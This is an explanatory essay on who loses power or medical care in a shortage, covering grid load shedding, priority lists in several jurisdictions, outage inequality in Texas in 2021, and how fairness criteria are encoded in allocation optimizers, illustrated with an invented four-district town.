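# Whose preferences count when an automated system allocates scarce power or medical care

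## What happens when there is not enough power or medical care for everyone?

When electricity or medical care runs short, someone has to go without, and software increasingly helps to choose who. An *allocator* is software that determines, with or without human approval, who receives a scarce resource. It may switch off districts of a power grid in turn, or score and rank patients for a hospital or transplant service. Its builders have to settle whose losses count and how much, even if they think of the job as engineering. Some people would have the program minimize total harm. Others would serve the neediest first, or leave the matter to chance or turn-taking. People also dispute the earlier question of whose wishes belong in the calculation at all, and what entitles anyone to settle it for those who disagree.

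The grid is the easier place to start, because there physics forces the choice.

### Why a grid has to cut someone off

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so production has to equal consumption at every moment. Operators track this balance by watching frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, which is normally 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than power stations deliver, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which writes North American grid standards, compare frequency to a patient's pulse in their joint inquiry, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

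A drop in grid frequency can cause further drops. Running too slowly can damage a generator, so owners fit relays (automatic switches) that disconnect it if the frequency stays low. Each disconnection reduces supply, which lowers the frequency further and causes more generators to disconnect. Load shedding interrupts this cycle by deliberately disconnecting some electricity users to reduce demand and keep the rest of the grid from collapsing.

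The Texas power grid came within minutes of collapse on 15 February 2021. Extreme cold was knocking out power stations faster than ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, could respond. Its staff ordered 1,000 megawatts (MW) of load cut at 1:20 a.m. and another 1,000 at 1:45. At 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, and the whole grid might have gone dark. The operators cut larger and larger blocks of load, 10,500 MW in all by 2 a.m., and got the frequency back above 59.4 hertz after four minutes and 23 seconds.

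Mainland Spain and Portugal did have a total blackout, at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to an uncontrolled rise in voltage rather than a shortage of supply, so it is useful here mainly as evidence of how long a restart takes. Spain had restored 99.95% of its demand by 7:00 the next morning, about eighteen and a half hours later, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Power from France helped, bringing the first substation back within ten minutes. Texas can import only about 1,200 MW, so it would have had much less outside power to restart with.

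An ordered power cut is usually far shorter than a total shutdown. The Australian distributor Powercor typically cuts power to each area for one to two hours, while restoring power after a total shutdown can take hours or days, according to its *Load shedding* page.

### Half a second, or a few hours

Some load shedding happens too fast for anyone to choose which districts lose power. Under-frequency relays open circuit breakers when the frequency falls to a threshold, typically within half a second. *Under Frequency Load Shedding*, from Australia's market operator, AEMO, describes them disconnecting load block by block until the frequency stops falling. Whoever assigned the relays to particular lines chose which districts they would cut off, perhaps years before. Texas rules require the relays to drop at least 5% of load at 59.3 hertz, 15% at 58.9 and 25% at 58.5. On the night of the near-collapse,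 the frequency fell to 59.304 hertz, 0.004 hertz above the first threshold. The relays don't always prevent a collapse; S&P Global reported that they operated in Spain and Portugal, but the system collapsed anyway.

A rolling blackout, in which load shedding moves from area to area on a rota, leaves more time. Operators order one when the frequency is sinking slowly or when they can see a shortage coming, and they can have hours of warning. After several power stations failed in a heat wave, the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across 14 central US states, announced on 20 July 2026 that it might have to order rolling blackouts. It lowered its alert a couple of hours later without having cut anyone off (McLaughlin, *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*, 2026). Ukraine, whose power stations Russia has been bombing, plans outages a day ahead. For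 Sunday 6 December 2026, the news agency Укрінформ announced scheduled outages around the clock in most regions (*Графіки відключення світла у неділю цілодобово діятимуть у більшості областей*, 2026).

### From the grid operator to the feeder

An order to shed load passes through at least two organisations. The grid operator knows how much demand the whole system has to lose, and the distributor, which runs the local wires, knows which lines it can switch off. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, from MRO, the regional reliability body for the central United States, describes the sequence there. The operator works out the total in megawatts, splits it among the local companies by percentages fixed in advance, and sends each one an instruction. Each company switches off circuits from its own plan and reports how much load it shed. The circuit is often a *feeder*, the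 power line serving one district. A feeder is usually the smallest unit a utility can switch off remotely.

In other countries too, the organization that decides how much power to cut is seldom the one that decides which customers lose it. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, in *Clarification on the Reasons for Power Outages and the Distribution of Electricity* (2025), explains that the national operator, Ukrenergo, tells each region how many of six customer groups must be off in each hour, but does not disconnect anyone itself. Local distributors write the schedule, and a state inspectorate checks that it is fair. In the Philippines in May 2026, the national operator ordered the cuts and the local utility cut power to each part of Cebu for about an hour, according to SunStar's *Rolling blackouts hit parts of Cebu* (2026).

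The software in this chain is mostly simple. Many of the companies MRO describes use a program that shows the load on each listed circuit and rotates the circuits after a set time. The American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding* reports that Austin's city utility had automated a rota of 15 minutes on and 10 minutes off, while the one in Lincoln, Nebraska, did most of the work by hand. In these rule-based systems, people write down the list and the timings, and the program carries them out. Most allocators in use, in medicine as well as on grids, are of this kind rather than learned models, which get their behaviour from training on data.

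Rotating outages only work while there are enough feeders to rotate. In February 2021, Austin ran through its prepared list early. "We were staffed for the worst, but the worst was worse," said Thomas Pierpoint, then the utility's vice president of engineering. Distributors across Texas had the same problem. They could not cut the lines that exemption rules protected, such as those feeding hospitals, and they were supposed to hold back at least another quarter of the load for the automatic relays. Once ERCOT's orders reached 20,000 MW, few feeders were left to rotate, and some households never got a turn back on. Load shedding saved the grid, but some Texans went without power for as long as four days, either because of the shedding or because ice had brought down their lines. That is several times longer than the Iberian collapse lasted. At least 210 people died during the freeze, and FERC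 and NERC connect most of those deaths to the outages.

Location also affects how much power people get. Outages planned in Ukraine for 1 December 2026 ranged from two hours in the Lviv region to 18 in the Dnipropetrovsk region, as Бондаренко reported in *От двух до 18 часов в темноте* (2026). The ministry had explained a year earlier that such gaps arise because the lines can carry only so much power over hundreds of kilometres, so one region may have a surplus that it cannot send to another.

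### How triage differs

Triage is the ranking of patients for treatment when there is not enough for all. The scarce resource may be a ventilator, an intensive-care bed or a donor organ. Triage resembles load shedding, with patients in place of feeders. A health authority or hospital writes the criteria, and a triage team or matching program applies them.

The largest difference between power and medical care is that districts can take turns going without power. Four districts can each lose an hour in an evening with only some annoyance. Two patients who each need a ventilator all night cannot take turns, and a donor heart goes to one person permanently. Some medical equipment can be shared, such as a dialysis machine that serves several patients in a week. Rotating power outages are also only suitable when a short outage does little harm. Lincoln's utility shortened its rotating outages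 from two hours to one during the 2021 freeze because longer ones were too hard on people in severe cold.

In triage, doctors can also give a machine to a particular patient who they know will die without it. A feeder switch cuts power to a whole district, so a distributor can't keep one house's power on without sparing the district, even if it knows someone in that house will die without power. Powercor tells customers on life support that it is unlikely to be able to keep their power on while it cuts the area around them, and advises them to have their own plan.

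If nobody decides how to allocate hospital beds, they fill in order of arrival, which may be unfair, but the patients in them still get treatment. On a power grid, an unmanaged shortage can cut off everyone's supply.

Patients competing for a ventilator all stand to lose roughly the same kind of thing, but customers on a power feeder may lose food, a day's takings, heating or the use of an oxygen machine. Anyone who wants a computer to compare feeders has to put all of these losses on one scale.

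### What an optimizer does

A rota program follows its list without comparing plans. An optimizer searches possible plans for the best one, and someone has to give it three things: the choices it can make, such as which feeder is off in which hour; the limits every plan must respect, such as how many megawatts must be cut; and an *objective function*, the formula whose value it makes as large or as small as possible.

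The first two are largely matters of engineering, but choosing the objective function requires a moral judgement. No allocation can be called "optimal" until someone has made that choice. A hypothetical town shows why.

The town is 10 MW short for four hours. It has four feeders and each carries 10 MW, so one must be off throughout the shortage. Feeder A serves a business district where nobody lives, B a rich suburb, C a poor district and D a middle-income one. Forty people in D depend on oxygen machines at home. For B, C and D, the cost of an outage is what residents say they would pay to avoid it. A household-hour is one household without power for one hour.

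| District | Households | Household income (dollars a year) | Outage cost (dollars an hour) | Cost if off all four hours (dollars) | Household-hours lost if off all four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, business | 0 | none | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
| B, rich | 4,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 16,000 |
| C, poor | 8,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 |
| D, middling | 5,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |

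If the utility switches only on the hour, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible plans. A person could check them all, though not for a real distributor with hundreds of feeders. Suppose the utility tells its optimizer to keep the money cost as low as possible. Writing a, b, c and d for the number of hours each district is off, the program has to minimise

200,000a + 60,000b + 20,000c + 40,000d, where a + b + c + d = 4.

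Cutting power to C for an hour costs less than cutting it anywhere else, and each additional hour costs the same, so the program cuts C for all four hours. This plan costs 80,000 dollars and causes 32,000 household-hours without power, the most of any plan in the set.

Now suppose the utility instead asks for the fewest household-hours without power. The program cuts A for all four hours, and no household loses power. This plan costs 800,000 dollars, the most of any available plan. The grid is the same in both runs, but the plan that is best by one measure is worst by the other.

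Cutting power to A rather than C spares 32,000 household-hours at a business loss of 800,000 dollars, or 25 dollars per household-hour. Someone who prefers to cut A must think an hour of electricity for a household in C is worth more than that. Residents of C value an hour of their own electricity at 2.50 dollars (20,000 dollars spread over 8,000 households), those of D at 8 dollars and those of B at 15 dollars. The program cannot tell whether the figure for C is low because an outage hurts less there or only because people there have less to spend.

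Neither formula contains a term for the 40 people on oxygen, so both plans leave D connected only by luck. If a fault prevented C's feeder from being switched off remotely, the cost-minimising program would cut the next cheapest district, D, for all four hours.

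## Who is cut off first today, and who chose the order?

Before any shortage, a ministry, a regulator or the utility lists the *critical loads*, which are users such as hospitals and water works that are exempt from load shedding or reconnected first. The rota covers everyone else. The table compares the rules in four places, drawing on the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability and Continuity of Service*, Southern California Edison's *Essential Use Customer Classification and Priority System for Rotating Outages*, the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) and the load-shedding page of Powercor, a distributor in Victoria, Australia.

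| Place | Who keeps power longest | What the utility switches | Who writes the list | How a user gets onto it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Hospitals, police and fire stations, critical water works, designated gas facilities | Circuits | The state regulator defines the categories; each utility names its circuits | An organisation notifies its utility; a doctor sends in the form for a patient at home |
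| California | 13 categories, including hospitals, nursing facilities, prisons, defence agencies and some refineries | Whole circuits | The state regulator | The utility checks which customers fit a category |
| Britain | Sites in four tiers, from power stations to steelworks | 18 blocks, each about 5% of local demand | Central government sets the criteria; network operators keep the lists | The site applies, usually with a government department as sponsor |
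| Victoria (Powercor) | Major hospitals, water and sewage pumping, major public transport | Large feeder areas | The distributor | The distributor's staff review their customers each year |

### Texas and California

The Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* requires the state regulator to base each utility's share of a load-shedding order on the utility's past peak demand in that season. Each utility must file its critical circuits and its load-shedding plan with the regulator and with ERCOT. Gas facilities are on the list of critical circuits because in 2021 distributors cut power to some sites that supplied fuel to power stations, which worsened the shortage they were trying to relieve. A utility that cannot keep both a gas compressor and a hospital running may use its discretion.

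The regulator's definition of critical loads also includes "customers with special in-house life-sustaining equipment", but this would do little for the 40 people on oxygen machines in district D of the invented town. Under a companion rule, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Critical Load Industrial Customers, Critical Load Public Safety Customers* (2018), a household gets this status for two years if a doctor certifies that someone in the home depends on an electric device to stay alive. The utility may check that the doctor's signature is genuine but may not dispute the diagnosis. The household gets notice of interruptions and some protection against disconnection, but no guarantee of supply.

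California's list of users exempt from blackouts has grown under pressure. Large hospitals had been exempt since 1982, but only if they had no backup generator. California Healthline's *Large Hospitals Exempted from Blackouts* reports that rolling blackouts in 2001 cut power to at least 12 hospitals with generators, and that an emergency motion on behalf of more than 500 hospitals followed within days. The state regulator ordered two utilities, PG&E and Southern California Edison, to exempt every hospital with more than 100 beds, with or without a generator. It later added smaller hospitals, then nursing facilities. Most other essential users still lose their exemption if they have enough backup power to last an hour.

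Each addition to the exempt list leaves fewer people to share the outages. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Curtailment Priorities*, PG&E could rotate outages over 51.0% of its load before small hospitals were exempted, 46.4% afterward, and 40.6% once nursing facilities were exempted too. For a shortage of a given size, everyone still on the rota would be off for about a quarter longer (51.0 ÷ 40.6 ≈ 1.26). The commission will not let the share of load available for rotation fall below 40%, because a utility with too little load left to cut could fail to prevent a grid collapse. It refused a blanket exemption for water and sewage works for the same reason, because they are on so many circuits that the utilities could no longer have carried out their plans. A water works has to request an exemption when an emergency arises.

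The commission also created a temporary category for customers whose loss of power would endanger the public, and let anyone apply. It received nearly 10,000 applications, and 405 customers ended up in the category. The commission let the category lapse in 2003, partly because the process had been so expensive and partly because it wanted businesses to manage their own risks.

In 2001, PG&E had about 22,000 customers on life support at home, none of whom were on the list of "essential" customers. The California Public Utilities Commission instead had utilities try to telephone them when an outage was imminent. It also declined to give households priority for exposure to extreme heat or cold, reasoning in *Extreme Temperature* that outages of up to 90 minutes carry little health risk, while cold usually becomes dangerous after more than eight hours. That argument is fair as long as outages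 rotate as planned. In Texas in February 2021, people who lost power went without it for an average of 42 hours, according to a University of Houston survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2021).

### Britain and Victoria

The stated aim of Britain's code is to distribute supply equally "as far as reasonably practicable" while keeping listed sites on. Network operators divide all other customers into 18 blocks and cut off each block in turn for about three hours. To keep the turns fair across short emergencies, the operator works through the alphabet from block A, and if the cuts stop at K, the next emergency starts with L, whenever it comes.

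The protected sites fall into tiers. Tier 0 is energy infrastructure whose loss would make the shortage worse. Tier 1 is for sites where a power cut would soon put lives at risk, such as hospitals with emergency departments. Tier 2 covers a wide range of sites, including water works, prisons, large care homes, major airports, some food factories and certain data centres. Heavy industry can qualify for Tier 3 if repeated cuts would cause damage worth at least a tenth of the site's fixed assets, or if the plant would take more than 12 hours to restart.

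To be protected from power cuts, a Tier 1 or Tier 2 site needs a letter from a sponsoring government department, and a factory needs an independent estimate of the damage. Most applicants must also explain why they cannot install a generator. If the network operator turns them down, they can go to the energy ministry. Private households have no such route to protection. National Grid, one of the distributors, tells customers that homes on its Priority Services Register, a list of people who need extra support, would be on the rota like any others. So a frail person in a large care home may keep their power while an equally frail person living alone loses it.

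Listed sites are only partly protected. If there is too little power for all of them, network operators use their discretion to decide which to supply, giving priority to "the maintenance of life" and to preventing disasters. When the national operator, NESO, has to cut demand at short notice under its Grid Code, listed sites lose much of their protection because there may be no technical way to spare them.

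At Powercor, by contrast, staff decide which areas have high priority, and the first areas they turn off are mainly residential. In the invented town, they would presumably spare the business district, A, and rotate the outage among the households in B, C and D. The program that minimised money losses also spared A, but Powercor publishes no estimate of losses. It gives only a general aim, to "minimise the impact to the community", which could equally well support cutting A first.

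### Living on the hospital's line

All of these systems can protect people whom nobody meant to protect. When a utility keeps a hospital's feeder on, every home and shop on it keeps power too. The California Public Utilities Commission found that in 2001 PG&E had about 2.0 million customers on exempt circuits, fewer than 1,700 of them essential. That is nearly 1,200 other customers for each essential one. If the same ratio held across the state, over 5.8 million people and businesses were exempt because of where they were connected.

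The commission thought this unfair and ordered the utilities to study rewiring. PG&E estimated that a new circuit to isolate one essential customer would cost between $500,000 and $1 million. The commission told utilities to carry out the projects that were worth the money and left the remaining neighbours off the rota. It also ruled that only the hospital can contest a change in its status, even if the change puts those neighbours back on the rota.

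British officials call the neighbours' consumption "associated load" and try to keep it small. A site normally qualifies for protection only if it has its own feeder or if protecting it would spare at most a marginal amount of other demand. Otherwise the network operator advises it to pay for a separate line or install a generator, though the ministry can order an exception. Anyone can look up the result in National Grid's postcode dataset, *Rota Load Disconnection*, which uses the letter V for both the protected sites and the neighbours spared with them.

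Exempting a hospital's feeder to protect the sick lengthens the outages on the other feeders. With no exemptions, each of the town's four feeders would be off for one of the four hours. If B, the rich suburb, has a hospital and is exempt, its 4,000 households lose no power, while A, C and D split the four hours and are each off for 80 minutes. The 40 people on oxygen in D then need batteries that last 80 minutes instead of 60.

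If the hospital had been in C, the poor district would have benefited. Sharing a line with a critical load favours whoever lives there, and in some cities that will be poorer people. Energywire's *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* (2021) reported that Austin's utility left downtown out of the planned outages in 2021 because a medical centre, a Covid-19 care site and City Hall were on the same network. The utility asked residents "fortunate enough to have power" to use as little as they could. The American Public Power Association adds that engineers could not have shut that network down without serious complications.

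### Who lost power in Texas in 2021

Texas is the best place to check whether exemptions or other factors made particular groups more likely to lose power. Utilities mostly keep their feeder records private, so researchers have had to infer who lost power from other evidence.

The most detailed statewide attempt used satellites. Shah (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, compared images of Texas on the four storm nights with images from the previous 13 months, in squares about 450 metres across. Each square got a score:

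z = (brightness during the storm − average brightness before it) ÷ normal variation in brightness

A square counted as blacked out if its score was below −1.6, the threshold that best matched the outage totals reported for each county. The raw images needed a lot of cleaning. Snow reflects light, so before Shah corrected for it, storm nights looked twice as bright as normal ones despite the blackouts. The method did well when checked against a separate network of voltage sensors in Houston. Of the areas it marked as dark, 89% had outages, though it missed about a quarter of all the areas with outages.

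By this measure, 18 to 19% of people in mostly white neighbourhoods lost power, compared with 33% in neighbourhoods with the highest minority share. Overall, Shah estimates that minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to suffer an outage. An early version of the analysis, which UMass Amherst announced soon after the storm, put them at four times as likely, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the method. Outage rates varied little by income, from 22 to 24% across neighbourhoods from the poorest fifth to the richest. Once Shah controlled for other factors, higher income was associated with a higher chance of losing power.

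Survey figures that Shah cites show a much narrower racial gap, with 72% of Black and Latino respondents losing power, compared with 66% of white respondents. The survey and satellite figures could both be right if most areas lost power at some point but minority areas stayed dark longer. A survey counts a household that lost power for only an hour, while a satellite that passes once a night is much more likely to detect an outage lasting days.

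Some evidence supports that reading. Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) surveyed 753 Texans by telephone and found that Black residents, renters and people with children had longer outages. In *Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues (2022) used telemetry data as a stand-in for outage records in Harris County, which includes most of Houston. They found that the most extreme outages typically lasted longer in poorer census tracts and in those with more Hispanic residents.

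Poorer areas did worse in Coleman's study but not in Shah's. Coleman measured how long the worst outages lasted in a single county, while Shah measured how many people lost power across the whole state, which could account for the difference. But Shah also mapped Harris County and found no clear pattern there. Badly hit neighbourhoods lay next to barely affected ones with similar populations. The racial gap appears in all of this work in some form, but the evidence on income is unsettled.

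Exempt feeders explain little of the gap, as far as anyone has been able to test. Having a hospital, police or fire station, or water plant nearby cut the chance of an outage by only about 16%, and Shah concludes that this does not account for the difference between communities. But the test is imprecise, because it records whether a critical facility stands inside a census block group, an area of usually fewer than 2,000 people, and not whether the residents share its feeder. A hospital's line may run through three neighbouring block groups and miss half of its own. The real effect could be larger than 16%, and its direction could vary from city to city.

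Damage is the other complication, because neither satellite nor survey data show whether an operator switched off a feeder or ice brought it down, and older lines may fail more often in some areas than others. Coleman and colleagues found that outages in the Texas freeze were 3 to 19% more unequal, on their index, than those after Hurricane Ida in Louisiana, where wind did the damage. That hints that deliberate switching made the inequality worse, but it compares two states with different kinds of data. Texas utilities now have to file their critical circuits with the regulator, so the regulator's staff could match feeders to census data and settle much of this question.

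### Cutting power where bills go unpaid

In Pakistan, distributors rank feeders by their losses, the share of the electricity sent down each line that nobody pays for because of theft, unpaid bills or energy lost in the wires. Feeders with low losses have few or no scheduled outages, while those with the highest losses can be off for many hours a day. The national regulator, NEPRA, has objected to the practice and fined distributors for it.

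The distributors do have an argument. Pakistan's shortage is partly a shortage of cash, since some power stations are ready to run but the distributors cannot afford to buy their output. Each unpaid unit adds to the debt, which paying customers or taxpayers eventually cover. If someone has to go without, it seems reasonable to start where the electricity is not being paid for. The threat of outages may also persuade people to pay their bills and to stop their neighbours from hooking wires onto the line.

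A feeder switch cuts off every household on the line, including those that have paid. Suppose 3,200 of the 8,000 households in C do not pay, and the utility cuts C for all four hours because of it. The non-payers lose 12,800 household-hours of power, while the 4,800 households that paid lose 19,200. Anyone in B who is behind on their bills keeps their power, because their neighbours are richer and mostly pay. This is the hospital effect in reverse, since people lose power because of whom they share a line with. Some of the energy losses may not be the residents' fault, since old and overloaded wires also waste energy, and the distributor is responsible for maintaining them.

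Long outages meant to encourage payment can also discourage it, because people have less reason to pay for a supply that is off half the day. The incentive argument has some force where a whole street can see who is stealing, but it is hard to justify cutting off paying customers where a distributor can meter and disconnect each customer separately.

### Rankings without a stated principle

Pakistan's distributors say openly what they are ranking. Elsewhere, the rule-makers write about sites, circuits and blocks, although they are in effect ranking people, and they mostly leave the reader to guess the reasons for the order. A hospital is presumably on the list to save lives, and a gas compressor is there because losing it would cause more outages for everybody. Prisons must be there to protect public order; Entergy Texas' *Critical Service customers* includes them alongside hospitals. A British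 steelworks qualifies because of the cost of repairs, and downtown Austin kept its power partly because it would have been difficult to disconnect.

These reasons are compatible until there is too little power for every site on the list. Then someone has to decide whether a compressor matters more than a clinic, and the Texas regulator leaves that decision to the utility. In Lincoln, Nebraska, the utility sorts critical loads into two tiers using what it calls a "best judgment" estimate, and its list of candidates includes both dialysis centres and the State Capitol. Britain puts life first, but only as a last resort, when there isn't enough power for all the protected sites.

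Fairness between districts gets even less attention. In a general clause on reliability, the Public Utility Commission of Texas forbids utilities to neglect low-income areas, but its priorities for an energy emergency do not mention income. California's 40% floor limits how far exemptions can shift the burden onto everyone else, though the state's commission chose that number to keep the grid from collapsing. A programmer could easily automate any of these lists. To build an optimizer from one, the programmer would also need to know how many extra hours without power in districts C and D are acceptable to keep one more nursing home connected, and none of the rules gives a figure.

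## How is a distributive value written into an optimizer?

An objective function has to put a number on how much one person's outage counts relative to another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which any ranking of plans can be written as a single formula over individual losses. A plan that is better for everyone must rank higher. The order of two plans must depend only on what people lose under those two. Very small changes in people's losses must not change the order abruptly. Many formulas meet all three conditions, and the choice among them depends largely on how far one person's loss can be compared with another's.

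### Weighted sums and strict rankings

The most common formula is a weighted sum:

minimise w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here n is the number of people (or feeders), L₁ is what the first one loses, w₁ is the weight on that loss, and so on. With equal weights, this is the utilitarian rule. An engineer who minimises total load shed has chosen it, perhaps without noticing. The review *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) calls it the "intrinsic fairness conception" of all optimization frameworks.

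Adding up everyone's losses assumes that they can be measured in the same unit, and that each unit counts equally no matter how much a person has already lost. One household losing power for four hours is then exactly as bad as four similar households losing it for one hour each.

Designers can set the weights by income or by social vulnerability. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) uses a social vulnerability index to set them for wildfire shut-offs. Weights protect particular people, but they do little to spread the burden. In *Fairly Extreme*, Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) doubled the weight on two of the ten loads in a small test grid, and the cuts moved to loads with lower weights. Average inequality went from 0.86 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means that a single load bears all the cuts.

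A weight that grows without limit becomes a strict ranking. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) gives each load ℓ a criticality value C(ℓ) between 0 and 1. If C(ℓ) > C(ℓ′), load ℓ′ is shed before load ℓ. This rule requires ordering the loads but not measuring losses. It still makes the most extreme comparison between losses, because the smallest loss in a higher category outweighs any amount of loss below it. That breaks Hall's third condition. If two plans are equally good for hospitals, the effect on homes decides between them, but a one-second difference for one hospital would override the effect on every home in the city.

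A programmer can imitate a strict ranking with a large enough weight. In the invented town, an hour's outage costs 40,000 dollars in D, the district with people on oxygen machines, and 60,000 in B, so the cost-minimising program cut D once C could not be switched off. Any weight on D above 1.5 would make the program cut B instead. A weight above 5 would make it cut even the business district before D, so in this town a weight of 6 works exactly like a strict ranking. A town with a feeder that was costlier to cut would need a higher weight.

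### The largest loss

A different formula ignores the total and looks only at whoever loses most:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

Minimizing the largest loss requires a judgement about who is worst off, but it doesn't require adding one person's loss to another's. The result depends heavily on what the designer counts as a loss. If it is hours without power, each of the town's four feeders goes off for one hour. If it is household-hours, A goes off for all four hours, because nobody lives there and the largest loss is then zero. If it is dollars per feeder, no plan gets the largest loss below $60,000, and three plans tie at that figure. *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies a refinement called leximin to sharing electricity between households. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-largest loss, then the third. Here it would cut power to C, the poorest district, for three hours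 and to D for one. A rule meant to help the worst off can therefore put three-quarters of the outage on the poorest district if loss is measured in money.

Dividing electricity equally can mean giving each home the same connection time or the same average power. Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing*, take three homes that need 1, 2 and 3 kilowatts and a supply of 5. Connecting the homes two at a time gives each of them power two-thirds of the time, but the smallest user averages 0.67 kilowatts and the largest 2. Another schedule gives them averages of 1, 1.2 and 1.2 kilowatts by keeping the smallest user connected all the time and the largest only 40% of the time.

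### One parameter between the two

A family of formulas called alpha-fairness moves by degrees from the total to the worst off. It counts benefits instead of losses. If u₁ is what the first party still receives, the program has to

maximise u₁^(1−α)/(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)/(1−α)

where α (alpha) is zero or more. At α = 0 this is the plain sum of benefits. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of logarithms, log u₁ + … + log uₙ, takes its place. As α grows, the smallest benefit matters more and more, until in the limit nothing else does.

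Sundar and colleagues decided against alpha-fairness because they saw no clear way to write load shedding as a sum of benefits. In the town, this is easy if we treat each feeder as one party and its benefit as the dollar value of the power it receives over the four hours. These are the best plans if the utility switches only on the hour.

| α | Hours off, A (business) | B (rich) | C (poor) | D (middling) |
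|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C's low dollar figure makes it the cheapest place to cut at α = 0, but the last district that should lose power at α = 2, where it counts as the one that gets the least from its electricity.

For most values of α, the designer has to put everyone's benefits on one scale with a true zero. The exception is α = 1, known as proportional fairness. Doubling the dollar figure for one district then adds log 2 to the score of every plan, which leaves their order unchanged, so the row for α = 1 does not depend on the dollar figures. Proportional fairness suits cases where nobody can say whether one party's benefit is larger than another's. According to Hall and colleagues, it already operates at scale on the Internet. It also never leaves anyone with nothing,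 because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Engineers who prefer to work with losses can raise each loss to a power p before adding them. With p = 1 the result is the total loss, and as p grows the largest loss increasingly determines the result.

### A cap on inequality

Instead of changing the objective, a designer can keep it and rule out plans that are too unequal. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, adapt it to the grid:

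G = (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) ÷ (2n(n − 1) × r̄)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of place i's demand that is lost, r̄ is the average of those fractions and n is the number of places. G is 0 when every place loses the same fraction and 1 when one place bears all the losses. The program still minimises cost, but only among plans whose G is below a chosen limit.

In the town, cutting C for four hours has a G of 1. Cutting C and D for two hours each has a G of 0.67 and costs 120,000 dollars. If G is limited to 0.6, the cheapest permitted plan is cutting B for one hour, C for two and D for one, which costs 140,000 dollars. Any limit below 0.5 permits only full rotation, which costs 320,000 dollars.

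A cap treats an equal fraction as an equal burden. It makes no allowance for someone in D whose oxygen machine stops. Using a measure of inequality as the only objective is also dangerous, because it can break Hall's first condition. Suppose two people lose 1 and 2 under one plan, and 3 each under another. Both are better off under the first plan, but the second has a Gini of zero, so a program that only minimises the Gini would choose it.

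### What fairness has cost on test grids

A fairer plan sheds at least as much load as the plan that minimizes total load shed. Sundar and colleagues measure this "price of fairness" as the extra load shed divided by the minimum, so a value of 0.24 means the fairer plan sheds 24% more load.

Fang and colleagues doubled the demand on a standard test grid with 14 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect) and removed its largest generator, leaving 440 MW to meet a demand of 518 MW. Without a limit on G, almost all the cuts fell on three buses, and one of them lost nearly its whole supply. Tightening the limit from 1 to 0.05 spread the cuts over most of the grid and increased the total load shed by only 1.03 MW, about 1.3%.

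Sundar and colleagues tested 9,765 patterns of storm damage on the same type of grid, and their results are much less comforting. They wrote fairness as a single constraint:

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(L₁² + … + Lₙ²) ≤ L₁ + … + Lₙ

For a given total, the square root on the left is smallest when all the losses are equal. Setting ε (epsilon) to 0 therefore permits any plan, and setting it to 1 permits only equal losses. In the worst damage pattern, the extra load shed rose from 0.24 times the minimum at ε = 0.1 to 4.02 times at ε = 0.9, which brought the total to about five times the minimum. At ε = 1, only 634 of the patterns had any permissible plan, because broken lines made equal losses physically impossible in the rest. Minimising the largest loss increased the load shed by as much as 10 times the minimum. These are worst cases, and such high ratios presumably come from patterns in which the minimum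 was tiny. Still, they suggest that Fang's 1.3% reflects a grid that lacked a generator but had its lines intact.

The constraint does have one practical advantage over the powers of p. A higher ε always requires at least as much equality and never reduces the efficiency loss. In over half of the damage patterns, however, the efficiency loss did not rise steadily with p, so an operator who raises p cannot be sure of getting more fairness.

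Another problem in household-level studies is that the more equal of two allocations can leave the worst-off home in a worse position. *Algorithms for Fair Load Shedding in Developing Countries* (Oluwasuji, Malik and colleagues, 2018) adapts electricity-use data from 372 homes in Austin, Texas, to Nigeria, and assumes that cheap smart meters let the operator switch each home separately. It compares four simple procedures on three measures: the total over all homes (utilitarian), the position of the worst-off home (egalitarian), and the largest difference between any two homes, used as a stand-in for envy. The procedure that disconnected the heaviest users first was best or tied for best on all three, for both discomfort and disconnections. Another, which cut off homes in the hours when they used least, caused the least discomfort per disconnection. But because those homes were drawing little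 power, it had to disconnect many more of them, and total discomfort was higher.

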